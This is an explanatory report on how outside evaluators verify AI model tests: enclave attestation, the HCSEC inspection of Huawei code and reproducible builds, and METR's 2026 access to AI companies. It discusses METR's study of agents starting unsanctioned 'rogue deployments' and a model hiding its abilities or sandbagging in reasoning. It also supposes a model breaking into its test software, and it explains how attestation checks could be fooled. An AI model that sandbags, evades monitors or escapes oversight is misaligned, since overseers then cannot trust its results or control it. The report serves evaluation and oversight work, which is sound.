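### Linking the tested model to the deployed one

An attestation can show that a particular file was loaded, but someone still has to establish that the developer uses the same file to serve the public. In the pilot, Google supplied the weights and streamed them into the enclave at startup. The technical report does not describe any comparison with the weights Google uses to serve its customers. Google had little reason to substitute another model in a friendly trial, but a developer hiding a dangerous model would have a strong reason to do so.

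An enclave's attestation doesn't cover data that enters after its software has loaded, unless someone arranges for that data to be hashed too. The security company Trail of Bits drew this lesson in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), after examining a working service in which enclaves process WhatsApp messages so that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, cannot read them. The company advises developers to hash all critical data and never to trust data they haven't checked.

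In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a system that lets customers check that the model they are using is the one that was tested. During the test, the enclave hashes the weights, the questions and the testing code, and publishes a signed statement that ties those hashes to the score. The developer also uses enclaves to serve the model to customers. Each of these enclaves checks the hash of its weights against the published statement before it starts answering, and stops if they differ. Customers can also get a signed statement linking an answer to the model and its score.

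In the biology example, a regulator could pose as an ordinary customer and confirm that the answers it received came from the weights that scored 12%. This would expose a developer that tested one model and sold another, but not one that used a stronger model only inside the company. It would also require the developer to run its public service in enclaves, a much bigger commitment than one test. The check would also miss a change to a filter outside the weights, which matters for a test of refusals like AILuminate.

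For their prototype of this system, Schnabl and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and had to compress it to save memory, storing each weight in only four bits. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4%, while a fuller version on a graphics chip scored 58.9%. Part of the gap came from a difference in how much text each version could handle at once. The enclave can prove that the small version came from the full one, but not that the two are equally capable. On a test for a dangerous ability, the compressed model could therefore give a falsely reassuring score.

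### Computing costs

The same prototype was slow, mainly because its enclave worked only on ordinary processors. AI models normally run on graphics chips (GPUs), which are far faster. Schnabl and colleagues measured the cost of processing 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
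| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave itself made the work about 2.2 times as expensive, mostly because it needed a larger rented machine. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with a GPU, with no enclave on either. Moving from a GPU to the enclave therefore multiplies the cost by about 48.

This is still affordable for a small test. If the model wrote 400 tokens for each of the 500 biology questions, the test would take about 30 hours and cost $12 in the enclave, compared with 17 minutes and 24 cents on the GPU. The main obstacle was memory, since a leading model wouldn't have fitted in the enclave.

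GPUs with their own enclave features have removed most of this penalty. Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of under 5%. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report a slowdown of about 7% for GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, running on eight GPUs. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclave services, so it has an interest in reporting low numbers. But *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also found, on newer chips, that changes to software and settings remove most of the slowdown.

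The GLM-5.1 result also suggests that the method can work for much larger models than the one in the Google pilot, which ran on a single GPU. The largest models need many connected servers, and Trask and colleagues list this as their next step. But connecting servers adds a risk that the timing of messages between GPUs will reveal something about how a model is built, even when the traffic is encrypted. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned of this after the 2024 trial.

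### Google as developer, landlord and verifier

Trask and colleagues say that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. That assumption is easier to accept when the cloud operator has no interest in the data. In the pilot, the cloud operator and the developer both belonged to Google, so AVERI had to rely on Intel and NVIDIA to keep its prompts safe from Google.

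The pilot also had to rely on Google in ways that the general design tries to avoid. Gemini's code uses Google's private components, and rewriting it with public ones would have been too much work for a pilot. AVERI therefore accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code and that the approved list of operations couldn't cover it. In principle, the unseen code could have saved the prompts, tried to send them out or altered the model's answers, although the software around it may have blocked any attempt to send data.

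The test had two further gaps. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the operating system used in the enclave, but outsiders can't compile an identical copy because the process uses Google's private signing keys. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation, so an evaluator that suspected Google of cheating would still have had to rely on Google to confirm that the machine was genuine.

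Google took much less risk. Its weights stayed in its own data centres, and the answers went to an evaluator that could have bought similar ones over the API. If the model had run on a server belonging to AVERI or a rival cloud company, Google would have depended on the enclave to keep the weights secret. The pilot is therefore better evidence that evaluators will trust an enclave with their questions than that developers will trust one with their best weights.

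None of this suggests that Google cheated, and the company disclosed the gaps. The pilot was mainly meant to stop an employee or an automatic system from accidentally putting logged test questions into the next training run, and it protects well against that. Protection against a company determined to deceive would need the missing code checks, an independent attestation service and probably a data centre run by someone other than that company.

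### Physical access to the server

Enclaves are weakest against someone with physical access to the machine, as researchers showed several times in 2025. In October, a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University defeated the enclaves on current Intel and AMD servers with inexpensive equipment. The team obtained keys used in attestation. An attacker with such keys could make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. The affected technologies included Intel's TDX, which the Google pilot used.

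AMD had responded to an earlier attack with a firmware update. But Intel and AMD said that the October attack was outside what their enclaves are designed to resist, and that customers should rely on physical security. This is reasonable advice for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the company guards its buildings well and has no wish to read the hospital's records. In the Google pilot, however, the guards worked for the developer, so physical security would not protect an evaluator against the developer.

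Moving the server to the evaluator's building would put the weights at risk instead. A third company could host the server, as Microsoft did in 2024, or both sides could guard it together. Joint guarding would bring back some of the cost of the neutral data centre, but for one rack of machines instead of a whole building.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers. Suppose there are three, and each has an independent 10% chance of being broken. Falsifying the result would require breaking all three, which has a 0.1% chance. But each machine holds a full copy of the secrets, so a thief needs to break only one, which has a 27% chance. The approach suits tests where a false score would do more harm than a leak, but few developers would consider a leak of their weights the lesser harm.

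New flaws that don't require physical access are also likely. sysdesign-wiki's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026) quotes Google's own researchers as writing that "new side-channel vulnerabilities are expected to be discovered". A side channel is an unintended leak, for example through the time a computation takes. A developer can't recall stolen weights the way evaluators can replace leaked test questions, so it has to consider flaws that someone may find after the test as well as those already known.

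In March 2026 the US government's CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the test must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. According to *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the work includes PySyft, and NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards. The agreement doesn't oblige any developer to submit a model. An agency with classified questions would presumably be stricter than AVERI about who owns the server and who checks the attestation.

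### Beyond fixed prompts

The pilot gave the model a fixed list of prompts. This works well for measuring how often a model gives harmful answers to typical requests, but poorly for finding the limits of what it can do. For example, it would miss knowledge that a model reveals only when the prompt contains a password. To look for that, an evaluator would need to examine the model's internal activity or fine-tune it (train it a little further).

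Enclaves can allow some deeper access. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has designed a system that lets an evaluator study a model's internals without taking the weights away. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, the evaluator can record activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it works, and change them to see how the answers change. The evaluator can also see which specialised parts of the model handle a given text, and calculate which words in a question influence the answer most.

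A trial of the system on GLM-5.1 ran about 33% slower with the enclave's protection on than with it off. Most of the slowdown came from the research tool, which makes the ordinary processor send instructions to the GPU one at a time instead of replaying a recorded sequence. Encryption slows the traffic between the two. A better-designed tool could avoid part of the delay, but even a one-third slowdown is a small drawback for a test that might reveal a hidden ability.

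Deciding what may leave the enclave is harder. If an evaluator could export the activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) entering and leaving an 8,000-by-8,000 table of weights, 8,000 suitable tokens, about as many as in a short story, would be enough to calculate all 64 million weights with ordinary algebra. Pour Demain's design therefore restricts and monitors exports. The safest rule would keep the raw numbers inside and release only a conclusion, such as whether the model's internal activity suggests that it recognised a dangerous question and held back.

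Fine-tuning could also take place inside an enclave, with the altered model deleted afterwards. Schnabl and colleagues mention this as a possible extension of their system. Fine-tuning needs much more memory than answering questions does, and the developer would have to approve training code as well as testing code. Neither the 2024 trial nor the Gemini pilot attempted it.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help with tests of advanced hacking ability. They write that if a model tried to alter its own weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. But they also say that the machine hashes the software as it loads, and that an administrator with remote access could change a program after that without affecting the attestation. A model that broke into the software during a test could presumably do the same, so the enclave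 would need to keep checking its contents throughout the test.

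## Government-supervised inspection of Huawei's source code

In an inspection with code access, outsiders read the developer's software themselves, whereas an enclave is meant to spare each side from showing the other its secrets. Britain began such inspections in 2010 with Huawei, a Chinese company whose telecoms equipment it used but did not fully trust. Harack and colleagues cite the arrangement as a precedent for checking AI.

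Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network, and it went on to supply several other large operators. The government wanted assurance that this equipment did not threaten national security, so in 2010 it agreed with Huawei to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Its staff examine the products that British operators use or have ordered from Huawei, including the source code, for flaws that an attacker could exploit.

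### Inspectors on Huawei's payroll

Huawei owns the centre, employs its staff and pays all its costs, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*. But the centre's main obligation is to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ (later its National Cyber Security Centre, or NCSC) approves the yearly list of products to examine. GCHQ also has a large say in choosing the centre's director. The director who retired in 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ. For the successor, Huawei drafted a job description that GCHQ agreed to, a GCHQ official chaired the interview panel, and Huawei ratified the choice.

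The inspectors must be British nationals and pass Developed Vetting, the clearance Britain requires of its intelligence officers. Vetting typically takes six months, and new recruits work under escort until it is complete. Three recruits failed in 2017 and had to leave. The requirement makes hiring slow. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the centre received 359 applications and made 12 offers between April and December 2015. Nine people accepted, but one later changed their mind. The staff grew from 25 in 2014 to 39 in 2019.

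Since 2014 an Oversight Board has supervised the centre and reported on it every year. GCHQ chairs the board and has the final say if members disagree. A Huawei executive is deputy chair, and the other members come from Huawei, government departments and telecoms operators. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checks each year whether the centre is independent of Huawei's headquarters. Its auditors, who also hold security clearance, look at budgets, hiring, planning and reporting, but not at the quality of the technical work or the security of the centre's computers.

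The auditors found minor problems but never a major one. In 2015 they noted that the head of Huawei's British business set the director's bonus and could use it to influence the centre. The board accepted this risk. The same audit found that an expired encryption key at GCHQ had stopped it from receiving the centre's reports electronically for four and a half months. In 2019 three reports on low-impact flaws reached Huawei before the government and the operators had them, and the centre changed its software to prevent a repeat. In its *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the HCSEC Oversight Board complained that in 2020 a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

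A company that pays its inspectors can put pressure on them. Huawei's funding doesn't seem to have made its inspectors much more lenient, since they spent years producing damaging findings, which the board published. GCHQ's control over clearances and its role in choosing the director probably helped them resist pressure.

Huawei also took a risk by giving its source code to people vetted by a foreign intelligence agency, which would learn about flaws in equipment that Huawei sold around the world. The centre normally reports a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases the NCSC can delay giving Huawei the details while British operators protect their networks, as it did in 2019. Huawei's own security staff approved the centre's new building in 2018 for storing all the company's source code, but the British government's vetting of the centre's staff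 protects Britain much more than it protects Huawei.

### From source code to a running program

Inspectors read source code, but telephone equipment doesn't run it directly. The code goes through several steps first:

1. Programmers write source code, which is text that other programmers can read. One line might tell the machine to refuse access if a password is wrong.
2. A program called a compiler translates the text into numbers that a processor treats as instructions. Other tools combine the result with ready-made components. This whole process is a build, and the finished program is a binary.
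3. The supplier sends the binary to its customers, who install it.

Inspectors want the source code because a binary is very hard for people to read. But a dishonest supplier could show them harmless source code and build its products from different code. The same problem exists for software whose source code is public. Reproducible Builds (2019), a project that works on this problem, points out that almost everyone receives such software already compiled.

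Inspectors can check the customer's copy of the program by building the program themselves and comparing the hashes. If the hashes match, the inspected code produced the customer's program, assuming that nobody has tampered with the compiler. If they differ, the inspectors learn very little, because two builds of the same code often differ even without tampering.

Many build tools, for example, write the date and time into the program, so two builds made a minute apart have different hashes. They may also record the name of the build folder, or combine the program's parts in whatever order the computer lists the files. A newer compiler may translate the same line of code into different instructions. *An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems* (Shi, Wen and colleagues, 2021) traces such differences to the computer on which the build runs, the build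 tools and the software itself. A malicious change may affect only a few instructions, so it could easily go unnoticed among thousands of harmless differences.

The remedy is a reproducible build. The supplier removes the sources of variation by fixing the recorded date, listing the files in a set order and specifying the exact version of every tool. The same source code then always produces a bit-for-bit identical binary, as Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues explain. The inspectors need the same build environment as well as the same code, a condition that SRLabs (2025) included in its definition in its audit of the Reproducible Builds tools. Any number of independent parties can then repeat the build and compare hashes.

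Some checks accept two binaries as equivalent even if they are not identical. *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds* (2024) compares several definitions of this equivalence. HCSEC aimed for "binary equivalence", which allowed differences that were easy to explain. This standard is easier to meet than an exact match, but inspectors have to judge which differences are harmless.

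### Eight matching builds in nine years

HCSEC first tried to match source code to binaries in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that Huawei's delivery team had been sending only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. A government review in 2013 praised the centre as the best way to ensure "complete access" to Huawei's products, code and engineers, but Huawei doesn't appear to have supplied the full code until 2017, seven years after the centre opened. When it resent all the code that year, every package was larger than before.

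It can be hard to tell from reading a copy of the source code that parts are missing. Trying to build the product from it is a much better test.

For its first three years, the board advised the government that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) repeated this conclusion, although no one had yet shown that the code in Banbury was the code in British networks. Partly for this reason, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) lowered the overall conclusion to "only limited assurance".

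By then Huawei and the centre were working on four trial products, and they had managed to make one of them, a piece of broadband equipment, build repeatably. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have. The other three products were late. In its next report, in 2019, the HCSEC Oversight Board described what the inspectors had found when they looked for the cause:

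- The virtual machines on which Huawei built its software still held files from earlier builds.
- Some compilers gave different results each time, and some tools changed their output according to settings on the machine.
- Components with the same version number had different contents.

The inspectors had reported many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected their findings at the time. By 2019 the NCSC and the centre agreed that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch than to keep trying to match one product at a time.

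The centre eventually matched eight builds in 2019. The Oversight Board said this gave confidence that the inspectors had examined those products, but it called the matching a "bespoke project" for Britain and doubted that it would last. It wanted Huawei's normal build process to make every release easy to match. Huawei also supplied different versions of the same product. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators, and matching one version would not verify the other four.

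| Year | Product evaluations | Builds matched | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | None reported | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | 27 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24 | 8 | No overall improvement in quality |

The pandemic caused much of the fall in evaluations in 2020, because the inspectors could do their core work only inside the secure building.

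### Flaws in the code

The inspectors were much more successful at finding flaws. They reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the rise to better inspection and some especially badly written components.

One study compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different releases. The newer one had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. The inspectors also found instructions that replaced a safe way of copying data with an unsafe one but kept a name beginning with "SAFE". The Oversight Board wrote that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice".

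In 2019 the inspectors found critical flaws in broadband equipment. Huawei patched them, but the patch added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences.

The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. This is plausible, given how widespread and careless the defects were, but a flaw planted deliberately can look exactly like a mistake. The centre's record is therefore strong evidence that skilled people with code access can find a lot of bad work, but weaker evidence that they would catch a skilled saboteur.

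Better inspection didn't settle whether Britain should keep using Huawei equipment. In 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions, and the NCSC feared this would stop it from giving enough assurance about some products. It advised operators to stop buying them, and in July the government announced that Huawei equipment would be removed from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The sanctions had also made it harder for the centre to buy tools. In November 2020 the centre moved to a separate company, still indirectly owned by Huawei, that was not on the American sanctions list.

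### Microsoft's Transparency Centers

Microsoft has shown source code to governments since 2003 through its Government Security Program. The company opened its first Transparency Center at its headquarters in Redmond in 2014 and one in Brussels in 2015, and later added others in Asia and South America. Officials from participating governments can go there to examine the code of Windows and other products and look for back doors. Microsoft runs the buildings and the computers, and visitors can't take the code away.

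These visitors work for their own governments, so Microsoft does not set their bonuses. Microsoft's code is also safer than Huawei's was, because it stays on premises that Microsoft controls. But HCSEC had a permanent staff who kept the code in their own building, wrote tools to search it and tested products in copies of operators' networks. A visiting official has less time and depends more on what Microsoft provides.

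Reading Windows source code in Brussels also doesn't prove that a ministry's computers run a program built from it. Officials would need to build the program themselves, or watch a build they trusted, and compare the result with a copy taken from the ministry. Otherwise, like the inspectors in Banbury before 2017, they couldn't tell whether the installed program came from the code they had read.

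### Inspecting an AI developer's code

Suppose an inspector visits the developer that reported a score of 12% on the 500 biology questions. Reading the code that runs the model could expose cheating, such as a rule that sends the evaluator's questions to a weaker model, a filter that spoils answers about viruses, or a scoring script that marks correct answers wrong. The inspectors in Banbury were good at finding problems in ordinary software like this.

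The inspector would then have to show that the developer's machines are running this code, a problem that took HCSEC years. This may be no easier for AI companies than it was for Huawei. Google's private components and signing keys caused similar difficulties in the Gemini pilot. A regulator that wants to rely on code access would benefit from requiring reproducible builds before inspections begin.

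The inspector must also show that the right weights are in use. This is simpler in one way than checking source code, because nobody compiles weights before using them. The inspector only has to compare the hash of the tested file with the hash of the file on the servers customers use.

Those servers are harder to inspect than Huawei's equipment. British operators keep that equipment in their own networks, so an inspector can ask BT for the software on a machine that Huawei didn't choose. A closed AI model stays with its developer, so an inspector would have to enter the developer's data centre, choose servers without warning and calculate the hashes with trusted tools. A hash reported by the server itself isn't enough, because the developer could program the server to report the expected hash while using other weights.

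Even when everything matches, an inspector cannot read the weights. Source code has named parts and steps that a person can follow, but a model with 8 billion weights is a list of 8 billion numbers. Reading one number a second would take about 250 years and still not reveal whether the model had knowledge of viruses. If the model gave out that knowledge only after receiving a password, the code that runs it could contain nothing suspicious, and the inspector would have to look for the hidden ability by experiment.

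A model's weights are produced from its training code and data, somewhat as a binary is built from source code. An inspector who read the training code and data might find the examples that taught the model to respond to the password. But to prove that this code and data produced these weights, the inspector would have to repeat the training. Building an ordinary program takes little computing power, whereas training a leading model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and small differences in how the chips round numbers can change the result. Repeating only parts of the training would take less computing power.

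HCSEC's timetable would also be too slow for AI models. HCSEC aimed to evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years, while AI companies release new models every few months and can change a filter or a system prompt within hours. Inspectors would need a check that runs automatically with every release, much as the NCSC wanted from Huawei.

HCSEC needed a full copy of Huawei's source code, but inspectors can hash and run an AI model's weights on the developer's own machines without taking a copy. Training code is harder to protect because a person has to read it. If the developer distrusts the inspectors' government, the inspectors' security clearances won't reassure it, and it would want controls closer to those proposed for assessors at a neutral site.

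## Outside evaluators admitted to AI companies in 2026

Britain could insist on seeing Huawei's source code because Huawei wanted to sell equipment to British operators. AI companies have mostly been free to decide whether to admit outside evaluators, and on what terms. In 2026 several of them gave evaluators access to things customers never see, such as unreleased models and details of how their own staff used AI. The evaluator in most of these cases was METR, the nonprofit that had tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

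### The terms of METR's four-company assessment

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it highly robust.

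The assessment went roughly like this:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, which is the working text a model produces before its answer.
2. Each company supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.
3. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company.
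4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote a public report on all four. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, it runs to over 300 pages.

Raw reasoning text can help a tester notice signs that a model is holding back. For example, a model might work out the right answer to a biology question in its reasoning and then give a wrong one. A tester with only the final answers would see just a low score. However, reasoning text isn't always a reliable guide to how a model reached its answer.

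METR assessed each company as a whole and intends to repeat this periodically, instead of testing one model shortly before its release. This suits the risk METR was studying, because a company's staff may use a powerful model for months before any customer does.

### Identifying the strongest model

Only the company developing the models has a full list of its unreleased ones. METR could test whatever it received, so it had to rely largely on each company's word that this included the company's strongest model.

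METR had some ways to notice a crude substitution. It also tested public models, so an internal model that did worse than the same company's product would have looked odd. The information about internal use and the pace of progress had to be consistent with the model METR tested. If a company had released a much stronger model in April, people would have asked whether its staff were already using that model in March.

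A careful substitution would be harder to catch. Suppose a company sells a model that scores 20% on the hazardous-biology questions, has an unreleased one that scores 30%, and gives the evaluator a third in its place that scores 22%. The evaluator would probably not suspect anything, because it expects the internal model to be slightly better than the product. To find the missing model, the evaluator would need to search the company's training records or the servers its staff use, because the company could leave the model out of its answers to any questions.

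Nothing suggests that any of the four companies hid its strongest model from METR, and many of their employees would probably have known if one had. But METR's conclusion is about the most advanced agents inside each company, so it holds only if METR saw them, which depends on the companies having told the truth about which model was strongest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the depth of access allowed a statement about risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed, but this caveat still seems necessary.

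In a separate collaboration started by an Anthropic employee, a METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic with access to internal systems. Someone in that position is more likely to notice which models the staff actually use than someone who sends questions from outside.

### Withdrawals and redactions

The four companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date, told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR had needed to submit some earlier evaluation reports for approval, and a month after the pilot report, OpenAI still had the right to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol results.

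METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the release of its non-public information, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. Unannounced withdrawals could badly distort a larger survey. If four of ten companies had a serious problem and three of them withdrew, the public report would show a problem at one of seven companies.

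Companies could also redact or anonymise their information. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it called subjective. It says the other redactions removed some interesting supporting details but nothing important to its conclusions.

METR made some concessions without being asked. Its wish to keep good working relationships with the companies affected how hard it argued against redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a regulator deciding which of the four to look at first would want those comparisons.

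METR has nevertheless published conclusions unfavourable to Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the section on the dangers of automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought a survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the next edition. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

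### Six METR employees at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this material and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

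METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

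Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) completed a smaller review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that allowed Anthropic to block publication altogether. They saw only the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic redacted nothing.

| METR's work | What METR saw | Company's control over publication | Result |
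|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot | Internal models, reasoning text, non-public information | Could redact its own information or withdraw silently | Some supporting detail removed |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | Internal risk report only | Could redact or veto | No redactions |
| Assessment of research at Anthropic | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

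The small review contained few secrets, so Anthropic had little reason to cut anything from it. Evaluators with deep access learn things that the company will not want competitors to read. More access can therefore give evaluators a better basis for their conclusions while readers see less of the evidence.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues that readers should see as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra accepts that outside scientists generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but says they shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions, and that reading the evidence lets them tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. The November assessment fell well short of this. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers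 can't examine that evidence to decide which interpretation they prefer.

Cotra also doubts that "verification" is the right aim at present, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. Evaluators should therefore investigate the risks themselves and produce new evidence. This is a good argument for broad access, but it applies less to precise claims. For example, an evaluator inside the company could check a reported score of 12% on 500 fixed questions.

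### AI Assurance Levels

The arrangements at these companies differ so much that a reader learns very little from the phrase "independently evaluated". Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), to describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What auditors examine | How far they suspect the company | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
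| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, using information from the company | Accept most of its statements | Best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Look for negligence and selective reporting | Near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Consider deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with the fewest untested assumptions | Can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

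In the biology example, an AAL-1 audit could find that the scoring script had marked correct answers as wrong. An AAL-2 audit could also find that the company had run the test five times and published the lowest score. Auditors would need AAL-3 or AAL-4 to have a good chance of discovering that the company had secretly given them a weaker model.

Depending on the level, auditors might interview staff and see a model's internal activity, its training process, governance records and figures on how the company allocates its computing power. These figures are especially useful for finding an undeclared model. If a company used ten million chip-hours for training in a quarter and its declared models account for only six million, the auditors should ask what the other four million were used for.

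Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that are too secret to share, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

METR's pilot seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It covered whole companies and used a lot of non-public information, as AAL-2 requires, but it relied heavily on the companies' statements and let them withdraw silently. The six-person team at Anthropic may be closer to AAL-2. Both arrangements fall well short of the levels that could deal with a company determined to deceive.

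An audit can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want those conclusions to lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. METR published its pilot report about nine weeks after the assessment period ended. The report described the risk in February and March, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

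The proposal comes partly from people who would do the auditing. Brundage works at AVERI, and several co-authors work at METR. They stand to benefit from more audits, but they know from experience how little access evaluators usually get.

### Inspectors working beside the developer's staff

Scher and Thiergart make a mostly practical case for inspectors, who can visit a building now, while enclaves need secure chips and a neutral data centre needs years of work. More generally, they argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready.

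Human inspectors can also change their approach during an evaluation. An inspector who finds the 12% score surprising can rephrase some of the questions, ask to use a different server, read the logs or talk to the engineer who wrote the scoring script. A program in an enclave does only what both sides approved beforehand, and getting approval for a change may take days.

Scher and Thiergart expect staff interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well too, since both have strong precedents and can help check many kinds of claim. They are most useful against deceptions that involve many people. Suppose 50 employees know that the company shows inspectors a weaker model, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one will report it is 64%. If only five employees know, the chance falls to about 10%. A state that can imprison whistleblowers or their families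 would be much less likely to be exposed than a company in California.

One of the two main drawbacks of inspectors is that, like assessors at a neutral site, they may leak what they learn. An inspector who spends weeks beside a research team will overhear a lot that is unrelated to the test.

To protect companies' secrets, METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and allows only the researchers evaluating a model to see its output (METR, 2026). New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. METR is still an attractive target for attackers because it holds secrets from four rival companies. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key for running public models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to get internal data through an access point that METR had exposed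 by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information was reached in either incident.

The other drawback is that inspectors may not be seeing the real system, because the developer controls the computers. Longer stays help somewhat, since a company that could stage a convincing demonstration for a day would struggle to keep it up for months in front of six people who use the same internal tools as its staff. But the company could still run a secret project in another building that the inspectors would have no reason to ask about.

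### Payment and continued access

A company that invites an evaluator can also withdraw the invitation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments. It relies on donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of leading ones. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need the companies' money.

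METR depends on AI companies for access to their models. The companies give it a large amount of free model use, and no donor can buy it access to an unreleased model. A company that dislikes a report can decline to take part next time and lose little, because it can find another evaluator or publish its own results. METR has much more to lose. One would expect even an honest evaluator in that position to make the concessions METR made in its pilot, such as silent withdrawal and the lack of comparisons.

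Other evaluators also depend on the companies for their fees. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better, and that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The equity rule would remove one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that hopes to renew its contract would still have a reason to be lenient.

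Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that supervises the accountants of American public companies.

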